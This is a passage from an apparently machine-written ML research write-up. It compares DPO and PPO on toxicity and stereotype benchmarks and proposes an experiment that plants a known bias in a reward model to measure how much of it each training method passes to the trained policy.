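| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Correct answers on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

DPO reduced toxicity more than PPO did, while PPO did slightly better on BBQ, which tests for stereotypes. The experiments measured how well each method reduced stereotypes and toxic language when rewarded for doing so, but not how much of the reward model's error reached the policy.

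Reddy and colleagues also repeated the GRPO run with a different reward model, trained on human annotations. Toxicity on BOLD fell only to 0.022. The two reward models differed in both training data and accuracy, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any particular bias.

The shared-scorer studies come closer, but they kept the scorer's bias fixed.

### An experiment that could measure bias transfer

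A direct test would start with an existing reward model $q$ and add a known bias:

$$r_b(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a response contains some feature that a program can detect reliably, such as a fixed closing phrase, and 0 otherwise. The researchers could add the phrase to responses or remove it to check whether $q$ already favours it. They would also fine-tune the starting model until about half its responses contained the phrase, so that both stored and fresh responses included enough examples with and without it.

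The scorer should be tested with several strengths of planted bias, perhaps with $b$ at −0.2, 0, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, after rescaling $q$ so that the difference in $q$ between two random responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1. The run with $b = 0$ would measure each method's side effects, and the run with negative $b$ would test whether the effect reverses when the bias does. The prompts and stored responses would stay the same at every strength, and only the scores and labels would change.

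Comparing only DPO and PPO would leave two explanations mixed together, because PPO uses both fresh responses and the size of the scores. Four kinds of training would separate them:

| | Learns only which score is higher | Learns from the size of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Offline DPO | Squared loss on score differences |
| Fresh responses | Online DPO | PPO |

Offline DPO would need two versions, one that always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred and one that samples the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities. Adding REINFORCE would help show whether PPO's value function or clipping makes a difference.

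The researchers should run each method at several values of $\beta$ and save checkpoints throughout training, so that they can compare policies at equal KL divergence. But as the earlier calculation showed, a policy can adopt a single feature completely with very little increase in KL divergence, so they should also compare policies with equal gains in $q$, which they can calculate separately from the planted bias. People, or a judge shown to ignore the phrase, would need to check that a higher $q$ means better responses.

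For a policy that uses the phrase in a share $F_b$ of its responses after training with bias $b$, a convenient measure of transfer is

$$\tau = \frac{\beta}{b}\left[\log\frac{F_b}{1-F_b}-\log\frac{F_0}{1-F_0}\right]$$

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective has $\tau = 1$. A value below 1 means the policy inherited less bias than the optimum would, and a value above 1 means it inherited more. In the earlier simplified example with $b=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, offline DPO would have $\tau \approx 1.6$ when the quality gap has a standard deviation of 1, and $\tau \approx 0.4$ when it has a standard deviation of 4. PPO's target would be 1 in both cases. The researchers could test whether DPO's $\tau$ falls from above 1 to below 1 in this way by training on sets of pairs with small and large differences in $q$.

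The experiment's required size depends on how much results vary between seeds. Suppose the share of responses with the phrase has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across otherwise identical runs. With five seeds per condition, an estimate of how much more a change in bias shifts that share under one method than the other would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of 10 to 15 points, but not one of 3 or 4.

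Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections to a reward model with at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the corrected feature. The same precautions make sense here, because otherwise a method might seem to inherit little of the planted bias when training had moved the bias to a feature nobody measured.

### What different results would mean

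| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| The phrase becomes more common even when $b=0$ and $q$ doesn't favour it | The training method itself changes the feature |
| Offline DPO responds to $b$ with random labels but hardly at all when the higher score always wins | Discarding the size of the scores hides the strength of the bias |
| Online DPO and PPO respond similarly, and both respond more than the offline methods | Fresh responses increase transfer |
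| Both methods that use the size of the scores respond similarly, and differently from both forms of DPO | The information in the scores matters more than the source of the responses |
| PPO responds differently from both REINFORCE and the squared loss | PPO's value function, clip or other details affect transfer |
| PPO and DPO differ at the same $\beta$, but not at the same KL divergence and gain in $q$ | One method optimised the policy further |
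| The order changes with the feature or starting policy | Neither method generally inherits more bias |

The experiment would answer the question for a given scorer, but a developer who starts with preference data also needs to know how the scorer becomes biased. To test this, one group of policies could train on the planted formatting pairs with DPO, and another with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Comparing the reward model's scores for formatted and plain versions of the same response would then show how much bias fitting the reward model introduced and how much PPO passed on to the policies.
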